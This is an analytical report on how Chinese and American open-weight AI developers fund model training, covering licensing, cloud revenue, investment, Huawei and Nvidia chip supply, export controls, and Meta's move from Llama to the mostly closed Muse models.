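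Selling access to models pays better, but hardly enough to train the next one. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax had revenue of $117 million and a gross profit of $21 million, and it spent $297 million on research and development. Its gross profit covered about 7% of that spending. At the same margin, it would need 14 times the revenue to cover all of it. Anthropic didn't cover its research costs in 2025 either, but by Epoch AI's estimates, its revenue minus inference costs covered more than 40% of its spending on R&D compute.

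Income from a developer's own service can grow as fast as training costs if use grows fast enough, as Z.ai's has this year, but a more expensive model doesn't guarantee this. A very large model does reduce some of the competition. Analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* say few customers will run a model as large as Kimi K3 on their own machines. The others have to pay a host, which needs a lot of hardware, more than Moonshot itself had in July.

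Custom installations for companies and governments are the least promising way to fund larger models. Each needs its own delivery and maintenance, so the cost per installation doesn't fall much as sales rise. These installations brought in 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, at a margin of nearly 49%, but Z.ai has deliberately cut them back, and their share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026.

### Cloud computing and advertising

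A company that sells computing power can give away a model and charge for running it. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, credits open models with raising demand for the cloud. A business of this size could absorb the cost of a billion-dollar model that would ruin a start-up, and its revenue grows as AI use grows. Cloud revenue may therefore be the source of income most likely to keep pace with training costs.

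However, anyone who downloads Alibaba's Qwen models can run them on Amazon's cloud, so publishing the weights helps Alibaba only to the extent that the extra customers choose its data centres. A chip maker such as Nvidia has less of this problem because it can gain whichever company hosts the models. Nvidia is betting that open models will sell more of its chips and software, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

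ByteDance earns money from AI through advertising. Its Seedance video model has made short dramas much cheaper to produce. About 128,000 came out in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025. More than 95% of that quarter's dramas were AI-generated. Their makers buy advertisements on Douyin, ByteDance's video app, to find an audience. This revenue could pay for a lot of training, but advertising gives a company little reason to publish its weights. ByteDance, for example, would earn just as much with closed models.

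### Charging the hosts

Some developers try to collect money from hosting companies through licences while keeping their weights public. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *27th July 2026*). Its licence for Kimi K3 sets a stricter condition for companies that sell "Model as a Service", which means giving customers access to a model with real control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or anything derived from it commercially.

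All revenue counts towards the $20 million, including revenue unrelated to AI. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

The exemptions are also generous. A company pays nothing to use K3 internally. It also pays nothing to build K3 into a particular product, such as a coding tool, as long as it doesn't also sell general access to models. If the product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, the company must prominently display the name "Kimi K3", but it still owes no money. Moonshot may therefore get publicity but no revenue from some of the most profitable uses of K3.

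Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from selling K3 on their clouds. The talks were at an early stage in late August, and the companies had yet to agree on how to audit the model's use and who could see the data. With a 30% share, Moonshot would bear none of the running costs and would keep more of each dollar than Z.ai keeps from selling access to its own models. Even then, the cloud companies would need to make $3.3 billion in K3 sales for Moonshot to recover $1 billion.

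Competition between open-weight developers limits what any of them can charge. A host that spends $1 running a model and owes its developer 30% of the price has to charge at least $1.43 to break even, but it could offer an equally good model with no developer fee for $1. According to *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026), almost all Chinese developers release their models under permissive licences. K3 therefore has to be clearly better than the free alternatives to be worth the extra 43%.

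It is also unclear whether a court would enforce the licence, because American copyright generally requires a human author and an automated process produces the weights. Developers would also find it hard to learn which model a host is running and how much the host earns from it. Large clouds may prefer to pay anyway. Amazon reportedly agreed in October to share its revenue from Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on undisclosed terms. This is better evidence for the approach than Moonshot's licence, because it is an agreement with one of the biggest hosts.

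Other developers are moving in the same direction. In July, Goldman Sachs described charging cloud providers for open models as "paid weights" (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). By August, leading Chinese developers were reportedly raising their prices and introducing commercial licences (Chen, 2026, *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*).

Licence income grows with the use of a model, so it could in principle keep up with training costs. Larger models may also make licence fees easier to collect. When a model runs on a single server, thousands of small hosts can sell access to it, and most of them aren't worth pursuing for payment. A model of K3's size requires a host with a lot of hardware, and such a host is likely to have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

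### Holding the model back

A developer can also sell its model before publishing the weights. Moonshot opened its K3 service on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July, which gave it 11 days without competition from other hosts. A longer delay would be worth much more, judging by how much traffic Z.ai lost in the 20 days after it released GLM-5.3 Flash.

As training costs rise, developers have more to recover and are more tempted to delay releasing a model's weights. Each month of delay adds a month to the lag between open and closed models, so rising costs could lengthen that lag even if open-weight developers had as much compute as ever and used it just as well. A developer can also protect its ability to recover the fixed cost of training by never releasing the weights of its best model, as Meta has chosen to do, but that model then no longer counts as open.

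The leading Chinese developers have so far shown little sign of long delays. DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its weights, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Moonshot's 11-day delay is too short to make much difference to a lag of several months.

### Investors and public money

A high valuation helps a developer fund training before it has earned the money from customers. If investors value Moonshot at $50 billion, it can raise $1 billion by selling 2% of the company. If they valued it at the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic, it would be worth $21 billion and would have to sell nearly 5% to raise the same amount.

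Investment can grow faster than revenue for some years, and in 2026 it did. Moonshot's valuation rose more than tenfold in about eight months. But investors are paying for income they expect later, so their money only postpones the fixed-cost problem. Rhodium thinks the continued expansion of Chinese AI firms probably depends on the stock market. A fall in share prices would first hurt the companies with the least revenue, which include most of the leading open-weight developers.

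Governments don't need a cash return. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) gives five reasons for China's open releases, including prestige, the wish to undercut American developers, and the state's ability to direct capital towards research. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Asia Society says the company's valuation rests partly on the expectation of long-term state support.

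A government could choose to increase public funding as fast as training costs rise. Rhodium doubts that China's government will do this for model developers, and expects more aggressive state investment to go mainly into chips. In 2026, state-backed investors supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI overall but 47% in chips and servers, which fits that view. Cheaper chips would help open-weight developers, but they would help Chinese closed developers just as much.

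### Pressure on closed developers' prices

Open-weight models may also reduce the money available to their closed competitors. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some models need more tokens than others for the same work, but Rhodium found a large difference in cost per task too. Most leading Chinese models completed a standard task for $0.04–0.50, compared with about $2–4 for the strongest version of Claude.

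Some American customers have switched to open models. Coinbase's chief executive said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. If enough companies did the same, closed developers would have to cut their prices, which would shrink the money left for training by a larger percentage than it shrank revenue. Suppose a closed model sells for $1 per million tokens and costs 15 cents to run. An 80% price cut would leave 5 cents instead of 85, so the developer would need 17 times as much use to make up the difference.

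OpenAI did make a cut of that size on 30 July 2026, two weeks after K3's launch, when it lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, according to 虎嗅网. A week later it made Luna the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and in August it temporarily reduced the price of Sol, its strongest model, by more than 20%. The timing suggests that K3 contributed to these cuts. But OpenAI also competes with Anthropic and Google, and the cost of running a model of a given quality falls every year, so it might well have cut its prices anyway. The deepest cut was to a cheap model, and customers have the most alternatives among cheap models.

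The leaders' revenue shows no damage so far. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by late August, three times its level a year earlier, though that was too soon for the cuts to have had much effect. In September, the New York Times reported that Anthropic expected to pass $100 billion by the end of the year, up from $65 billion in July. Anthropic's spending on computing also kept rising in the third quarter. You and Bye see signs that the two companies' combined growth slowed during 2026, from nearly doubling in the first quarter to doubling in about four months. But the slowdown began before K3 came out, and growth is still faster than in 2025.

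OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and at Rhodium's multiples each is worth about $1.4 trillion. Those valuations make sense only if both companies can keep charging far more than their models cost to run. If investors came to expect the companies' prices to fall to Chinese levels, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to raise money for larger training runs, even while their sales were still growing.

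A price war would probably hurt most open-weight developers sooner than closed ones. Anthropic's gross margin is about 65%, so it could halve its prices and still cover its running costs. MiniMax's margin is 18%, so it would lose money on every sale if it cut prices by 20%.

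## The money and chips behind Chinese open-weight models

Sales of open-weight models don't yet pay for training their successors, so developers need investors or a parent company with other income. Chinese developers found plenty of money in 2026, but they have had more trouble getting computing power, because American export controls keep the best chips from them and Chinese factories make too few substitutes.

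Most of the amounts in this table come from press reports, since DeepSeek and Moonshot publish no accounts.

| Company | New money in 2026 | Computing | Are the strongest model's weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | HK$80 billion ($10 billion) share sale announced | Its own cloud, data centres and chips | Not always |
| DeepSeek | about 151 billion yuan ($22 billion) | One-gigawatt site planned in Inner Mongolia | Yes (V4-Pro) |
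| Moonshot | about $7.5 billion by August | Rented, with its own data centres planned | Yes (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Z.ai | about 4 billion yuan ($0.6 billion), with 15 billion more planned | Gigawatt-scale site under way | Yes (GLM-5.3) |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong listing, with a second listing planned | Its own data centres planned | Yes, for its language models |

### Alibaba

Alibaba is the only one of the five with large businesses outside AI, mainly online shopping and cloud computing, so if investors lost interest in AI, it could keep developing models at a slower pace, while a start-up might have to stop. Alibaba and Tencent together put about 120 billion yuan ($18 billion) into AI equipment and buildings in one quarter, Huxiu reported in August. The spending strained both companies' cash flow, and Alibaba announced it would sell HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI, its first such sale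 since it listed in Hong Kong. The share sale would raise roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing in one quarter.

But Alibaba's money helps open-weight models only when Alibaba releases the weights. It has done so for many Qwen models but has kept some of the largest closed. For example, it had already released the weights of smaller Qwen3 models when, in September 2025, it offered Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, only as a service. If Alibaba trains a billion-dollar model and keeps it closed, that spending counts on the closed side of the compute ratio.

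Alibaba also supplies its competitors. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) explains that Chinese start-ups can rent computing power from cloud companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. In a shortage, a cloud company has to choose between renting out computing power and using it for its own models. This may be one reason DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all been hiring people to run or procure data centres.

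### DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside money in its first three years, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge fund. In 2026 it raised about 151 billion yuan in two rounds, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). The first, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang. The second closed on 22 October at about 100 billion.

Accounts from the summer put each round at about 50 billion yuan, but DeepSeek raised its target for the second several times. *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives a matching figure for the final amount. DeepSeek hasn't published any details itself, but company registration records list investors in the second round, including Tencent, the battery maker CATL, and the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial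 Investors in New Fundraiser*, 2026).

DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, and at that rate this money would cover its losses for more than a century. It raised money partly to keep its researchers. Ten of the nearly 300 people listed as authors on its V4 report had left by the time it came out, and an outside investment put a market price on the share options of those who stayed. Most of the money will probably go into computing, though. In the summer, when Liang expected the two rounds to bring in about 100 billion yuan, he reportedly hoped to spend it all within half a year.

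At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, DeepSeek's $22 billion would pay for less than seven months of computing. But DeepSeek's budget has grown much faster than Anthropic's. If DeepSeek spent all the money on hardware that lasts five years, it would use up about $4.4 billion of hardware a year, roughly a sixth of the $25 billion that OpenAI may spend on R&D compute in 2026. The actual share will be lower, because DeepSeek will also need money for staff and for serving customers. Even so, Z.ai and MiniMax were spending only between 1/35 and 1/23 as much as OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, so the best-funded open-weight developer has probably narrowed the funding gap.

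### Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax

Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Huxiu. Z.ai had about 2.3 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025. It raised about 4 billion yuan more by listing in Hong Kong on 8 January and wants another 15 billion from a listing in Shanghai. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day after Z.ai and is also seeking a second listing. At the time, both companies were losing more than $10 for every dollar they earned, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026).

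Companies in this position have to raise more every year to keep up. If Moonshot had to match the threefold to fourfold annual growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing budgets with new investment alone, it would need $22–30 billion in 2027 and $68–120 billion in 2028. Investors now value the company at about $50 billion. Its valuation or its revenue would therefore have to rise several-fold in two years. That is possible, since both have done so in 2026.

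Z.ai's share price reached HK$2,980 on 22 June but had fallen 84% by 20 October. At the lower price, the company would have to sell about six times as many shares to raise the same amount. Moonshot, another open-weight developer, caused part of the fall. Gordon reported that Z.ai's shares lost 40% in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. A better open-weight model from one company can therefore make it harder for another to pay for its next model.

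### More money than chips

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at its new site in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reported in September. Huawei was then asking more than 250,000 yuan per chip, so the order would cost about 40 billion yuan. DeepSeek has raised nearly four times that. But according to Huxiu, Huawei could supply DeepSeek with only about 16,000 chips at first and had raised the price by 20–50% in two months because fast memory was scarce. The big internet companies were getting well over 100,000 chips.

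Huawei's 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, according to Epoch AI. The 160,000 chips in the largest order DeepSeek is known to be planning would therefore equal about 80,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, also according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek has other chips as well, which this comparison leaves out.

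Huawei's chips also provide less computing per dollar. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and has 6.75 times the peak speed of Huawei's 950 in a low-precision format. The 950DT costs nearly as much, at 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), so a dollar spent on the Nvidia chip buys about six times as much arithmetic. If DeepSeek spent a sixth of OpenAI's budget and bought only Huawei chips at that price, it would get about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's computing.

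The sixfold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which reduces the disadvantage to 3.4-fold. An analyst quoted by Gordon said that a Chinese company could buy ten local chips for the price of one Nvidia chip, perhaps thinking of cheaper local chips or of what Nvidia chips cost once they reach China. But the price Huawei actually charges for its best chip in a shortage is probably the better guide, and at that price a comparison of budgets greatly understates the compute ratio.

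The chip shortage affects all of China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, worth 23 million. In computing power, Huawei's output is thus less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favourable end of the estimate. Google's partner Broadcom delivered another 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter alone, more than twice what Huawei is expected to make all year. Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon and Alibaba, also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same Chinese-made memory.

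When supply is this tight, more money for every Chinese developer mostly raises the price of chips. DeepSeek can outbid Z.ai for a shipment, but doing so doesn't make more chips available. The large sums raised in 2026 are therefore a poor predictor of how much computing power open-weight developers will have in 2027.

### Data centres

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's own site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. The estimate is based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment. The site cost about $6.4 billion. It has about 5% of Colossus 2's capacity, using the more recent estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Epoch AI gives 7%, which Horinger will reach only when its next building opens, probably in late December.

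Horinger should then grow slowly, to 141,000 H100-equivalents in February 2028. If Meta's Hyperion has reached 3.7 million by then, as planned, Horinger will have less than 4% of the largest American site's capacity.

Another site in the region is growing much faster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data centre with about 123,000 H100-equivalents that ByteDance may own and use. Epoch AI expects it to reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. That would be about as fast as the largest sites worldwide are growing, so a rich Chinese company may be able to keep pace in percentage terms, though from a much lower level. However, ByteDance isn't one of the main open-weight developers, and the chips it gets are unavailable to those that are, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

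A data centre's power draw can be a misleading measure of its computing capacity, because some chips do less computing per watt. DeepSeek's site in Ulanqab should eventually draw about one gigawatt, and part of it could start operating in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Colossus 2 draws about the same amount of power. The building at Horinger that should open in 2028 will use about 135 megawatts to run some 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips, adding 37,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, a gigawatt of these chips provides about 270,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. Newer chips would improve the figure by the time DeepSeek fills its site.

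### Training on Chinese chips

Until recently, Chinese developers used domestic chips mainly to run finished models. Wu and colleagues concluded from the skills listed in job advertisements and from company publications that Chinese laboratories rarely pretrain large models on these chips. Z.ai trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips, but it has only 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than these laboratories' largest models.

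The difficulty is partly software. Leading AI companies have used Nvidia's programming tools for years and reported their faults. Huawei's tools are less mature, so its chips spend more time idle while data arrives or someone fixes an error. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for a model called R2 on Huawei chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek then went back to using Nvidia chips.

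The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese-made processors. Gordon reported that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases from February 2026. If Meituan's account is right, Chinese chips are already good enough to train an open-weight model some months behind the frontier, though perhaps at a much higher cost.

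In September, DeepSeek reportedly intended to use its new Huawei chips only for serving customers. By October, Huxiu reported that Huawei engineers were working in DeepSeek's offices and that pretraining on the 950DT could begin before the end of the year. Huawei also planned to reserve most of the first batch of its next chip, the 960DT, for DeepSeek. Pretraining on Huawei chips was still only a plan, and DeepSeek was still looking for more Nvidia chips.

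Using Huawei's chips to serve customers can help with training by freeing better chips for it, and serving is where Huawei is least behind. Generating text requires repeatedly moving a model's parameters from memory to the processor, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Huawei's 950DT is nearly seven times slower than Nvidia's B300 at arithmetic, but only two times slower at moving data.

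### Nvidia chips, bought and rented

OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Tom's Hardware adds that Moonshot's suppliers didn't have enough of them in one place, so the company had to link eight-chip servers across several data centres. Long distances between servers slow down training because the chips have to exchange results constantly. K3 still came close to the frontier, but Moonshot's next model, K4, is to be larger and would need more Nvidia chips.

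The United States began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022 and has since both tightened and loosened the restrictions. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, began considering each licence application to sell Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China separately, instead of refusing them by default (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)).

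H200 exports to China could matter more than anything Huawei does in the next two years. The CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, calculated that if China received three million H200s in 2026, its own chip makers could not supply as much computing power before 2028 or 2029. An H200 does the same amount of arithmetic as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output this year. But three million is the number the export policy might permit, not the number that have arrived, and Beijing has its own controls on importing Nvidia chips.

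The other way for Chinese companies to get Nvidia chips is to use them abroad. They could buy the chips through a subsidiary outside China or rent time on chips that somebody else owned. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they are, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains. Renting from a foreign owner remained easier because the Chinese customer never takes possession of a chip.

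#### The rule of 19 November

The American government has now tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

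The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies building data centres in these countries can qualify for an exemption. Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip factories to accept orders from designers that the United States hasn't approved, which could affect Chinese companies that want a foreign factory to make the AI chips they design.

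Companies can still apply for licences, so the requirement's effect depends largely on how many BIS grants and how it interprets "significant". That interpretation matters because a start-up could serve customers with a few thousand rented chips but would need far more to train a frontier model. BIS (2026) says the rule's purpose is to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips, which suggests that it won't grant many licences for large training runs.

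A developer that lost access to the chips it rents abroad would probably need longer to train each new model. If the interval between Moonshot's major releases grew from six months to twelve, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. This would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model came as close to the frontier at release as before.

The overall lag of open-weight models would grow by less than that, as long as other developers released strong models in between. But the same rule applies to DeepSeek and Z.ai. Developers that have the most Huawei chips, or that bought Nvidia chips before the controls tightened, should lose the least.

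### Action against distillation

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials and Anthropic accused it of distilling American models, which Moonshot denied (Egypt Independent). The United States has also threatened sanctions over distillation. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry said that Chinese models have followed American ones very quickly, and that some lead the world. That speed is weak evidence either way, because a company copying American models would also follow quickly.

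Stopping distillation would leave the compute ratio unchanged but reduce a follower's gain from copying. In the earlier example with a compute ratio of ten, reducing that gain from a factor of three to a factor of two would lengthen the lag from about five months to about seven. Ending copying completely would lengthen it to ten months.

A real crackdown would probably do less, at least at first. Developers already have the text they collected in earlier years, and they can distil other open-weight models. Lambert thought American models contributed little to K3. Sanctions could still hurt a developer in other ways. For example, if they kept Amazon and Microsoft from dealing with Moonshot, it would lose any hope of a share of the revenue from K3, and American investors might be afraid to buy its stock.

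### How long the shortage could last

Chinese chip production depends mostly on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024, and will probably have used them up by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is making this year use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory instead.

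The table shows how many times more computing power Nvidia produces than Huawei. The last row is an extension of Epoch AI's scenario for 2030, not Epoch AI's own figure. It assumes that Nvidia's output keeps doubling every year. Epoch AI expects it to roughly double each year until 2028.

| Year and assumptions | Nvidia's output as a multiple of Huawei's |
|---|---|
| 2026, all of Huawei's sources of memory | about 26 |
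| 2026, Chinese-made HBM only | nearly 200 |
| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | about 100 |
| 2030, very fast growth of Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output unchanged since 2028 | about 7 |
| 2030, very fast growth of Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output doubling every year | about 28 |

If the stockpile runs out and nothing replaces it, the disadvantage grows about fourfold by 2028, from 26 to 100. That is probably too pessimistic, because Huawei can keep making chips with slower memory and some foreign HBM will get past the controls. But Epoch AI calculates that even if smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as China supplied to Huawei in 2028, Huawei's output would be only 11% of Nvidia's. The controls will therefore most likely increase the compute ratio over the next two or three years for any developer that depends on Chinese chips.

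After that, it could narrow. Chinese production of HBM is growing quickly, and investors are eager to fund more. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, was worth 3.28 trillion yuan (about $480 billion) after its first day of trading in Shanghai in July. DeepSeek's new investors include a fund started by a chip company whose chairman also founded CXMT, and another linked to SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors. These investors may help DeepSeek get chips sooner than it could with cash alone.

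However, the 2030 scenario is optimistic because it assumes that China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, in factories that mostly don't exist yet. By then, processors will have become the main problem. Export controls keep advanced manufacturing machines out of China, so SMIC fits about half as many transistors on a given area as Nvidia's supplier TSMC does, and Epoch AI expects this to continue until 2030. Even in this scenario, if Nvidia keeps doubling its output, Huawei only returns to about its current position relative to Nvidia. It gets much closer only if Nvidia's growth stops.

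The outlook is better for serving customers. Measured by memory speed rather than arithmetic, and counting only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei falls from 71-fold in 2026 to 32-fold in 2028. Chinese developers could then serve more customers on domestic chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training, which would ease the shortage somewhat before 2030.

Huawei's chip output has nearly doubled in 2026. If open-weight developers' training compute doubled every year while that of the leading closed developers grew fivefold, the lag would lengthen by about four months a year, according to a rough calculation that assumes copying remains as useful as it is now. A large shipment of H200s or a generous licensing policy could remove most of that effect for a year or two.

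The compute ratio may well rise, but for Chinese developers the main causes would be law and limited manufacturing capacity, not the price of a training run. DeepSeek could already pay for a much larger cluster than it can get. Rising compute requirements make the chip shortage worse, because a stock of chips that was enough for K3 may be too small for a model that needs several times the compute. But an American decision to sell more chips would reduce the ratio without making training cheaper.

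More chips might not lead to more open-weight models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes an expert, Chan, who argues that limited computing makes publishing the weights more attractive. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its model can still gain influence if others host it. If Moonshot had enough chips to serve all its customers, it would have one less reason to publish its best model's weights.

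## Meta's move to closed models and the American companies still releasing weights

Meta is a good test of whether open-weight developers fall behind because they run out of money. It can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for, and its advertising business funds some of the largest data centres in the world. In 2024 it was the leading developer of open-weight models, but less than two years later it launched a new flagship model without releasing the weights.

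### From Llama to Muse

In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so by the six-times formula pretraining took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly twice the high estimate for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released two years later. Raschka puts the Llama model 71 days behind the closed frontier at release.

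Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the decision to release Llama's weights in his essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. As Ho summarises it for Epoch AI, he argued that open models protect users' privacy, that they are safer because many people examine them, and that outside developers would improve Meta's models. Zuckerberg also pointed out that Meta didn't sell access to its models, so giving Llama away cost it no revenue. Meta therefore didn't have Z.ai's problem of being undercut by other hosts.

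The next generation, Llama 4, went badly. Meta released two of the models in April 2025, and critics alleged that their training data contained answers to benchmark questions. Meta denied training on test sets, according to Weiss (2026). Meta had also announced a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with about two trillion parameters, but never released it. By that summer, the press was reporting discussions inside Meta about abandoning Behemoth for a closed model.

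Meta then rebuilt its AI research. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as *Life After Llama* recounts. Wang's team spent nine months on its first model, Muse Spark. Meta released it as a closed model in April 2026 and was already planning a version under an open-source licence, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026).

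| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| about 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Public |
| early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Public |

Meta released the promised open version after six months. The first weights it made public were for Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a single graphics chip. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that on the same day, Meta promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. It kept the promise in October with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable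 US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

In September, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote that "a major US lab returned to open weights" during the previous six weeks. He almost certainly meant Meta, whose announcement of 10 August fits the date and the description.

Meta has released the weights of Muse Spark Open, but it hasn't gone back to releasing the weights of its best model, as it did in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B. Muse Spark Open came out about ten weeks after the closed version of the same model and three days after Muse Wonder, which Meta considers its most capable series and offers only through its own service. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Muse Wonder near the top of the closed models, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and level with GPT-6 Astra. He places Muse Spark Open behind Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both of which had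 been out for months.

The weights Meta released in 2026 may have taken less pretraining compute than those it released in 2024. Muse Spark Open uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as Llama 3.1 405B, so Meta would have had to train it on about 150 trillion tokens to match Llama's pretraining compute, more than four times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Reinforcement learning probably makes up some of the difference.

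### Why Meta changed course

Training costs are the weakest explanation for Meta's move to closed models, though they would best support the argument about rising costs. Meta paid $14.3 billion for its share of Scale AI, nearly 30 times the highest public estimate for any training run, which is $500 million for Grok 4. Its free cash flow turned negative only in 2026, after it had begun to move away from open releases. In a July 2025 letter reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had "the resources and the expertise" to build the infrastructure it needed.

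The same letter contains the best-known evidence that safety was a reason for closing Meta's models. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta has since acted on this to some extent. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights were to be public, and Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

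Safety explains a delay better than it explains keeping the first Muse Spark closed. That model was still catching up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and anyone could already download strong Chinese models, so releasing its weights would have added little danger. Extra safety training also protects a model less when its weights are public than when people can use it only through the company's own service. In a report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November, the chairs of two congressional committees say that someone with a few thousand dollars of compute can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model.

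On a call with investors on the day of the letter, Zuckerberg also said that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and that he wondered whether sharing them would mainly help Meta's competitors. The concern about competitors isn't new, though. The licence for earlier Llama models already required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and Meta published the weights anyway.

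In August 2026, Zuckerberg defended other developers' right to copy. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* quotes his principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which he wants American law to protect for distillation. But the conditions of Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open extend to the model's outputs, according to Lambert, which makes it legally unclear whether another developer can train on them. Companies above a revenue threshold also need a separate agreement with Meta.

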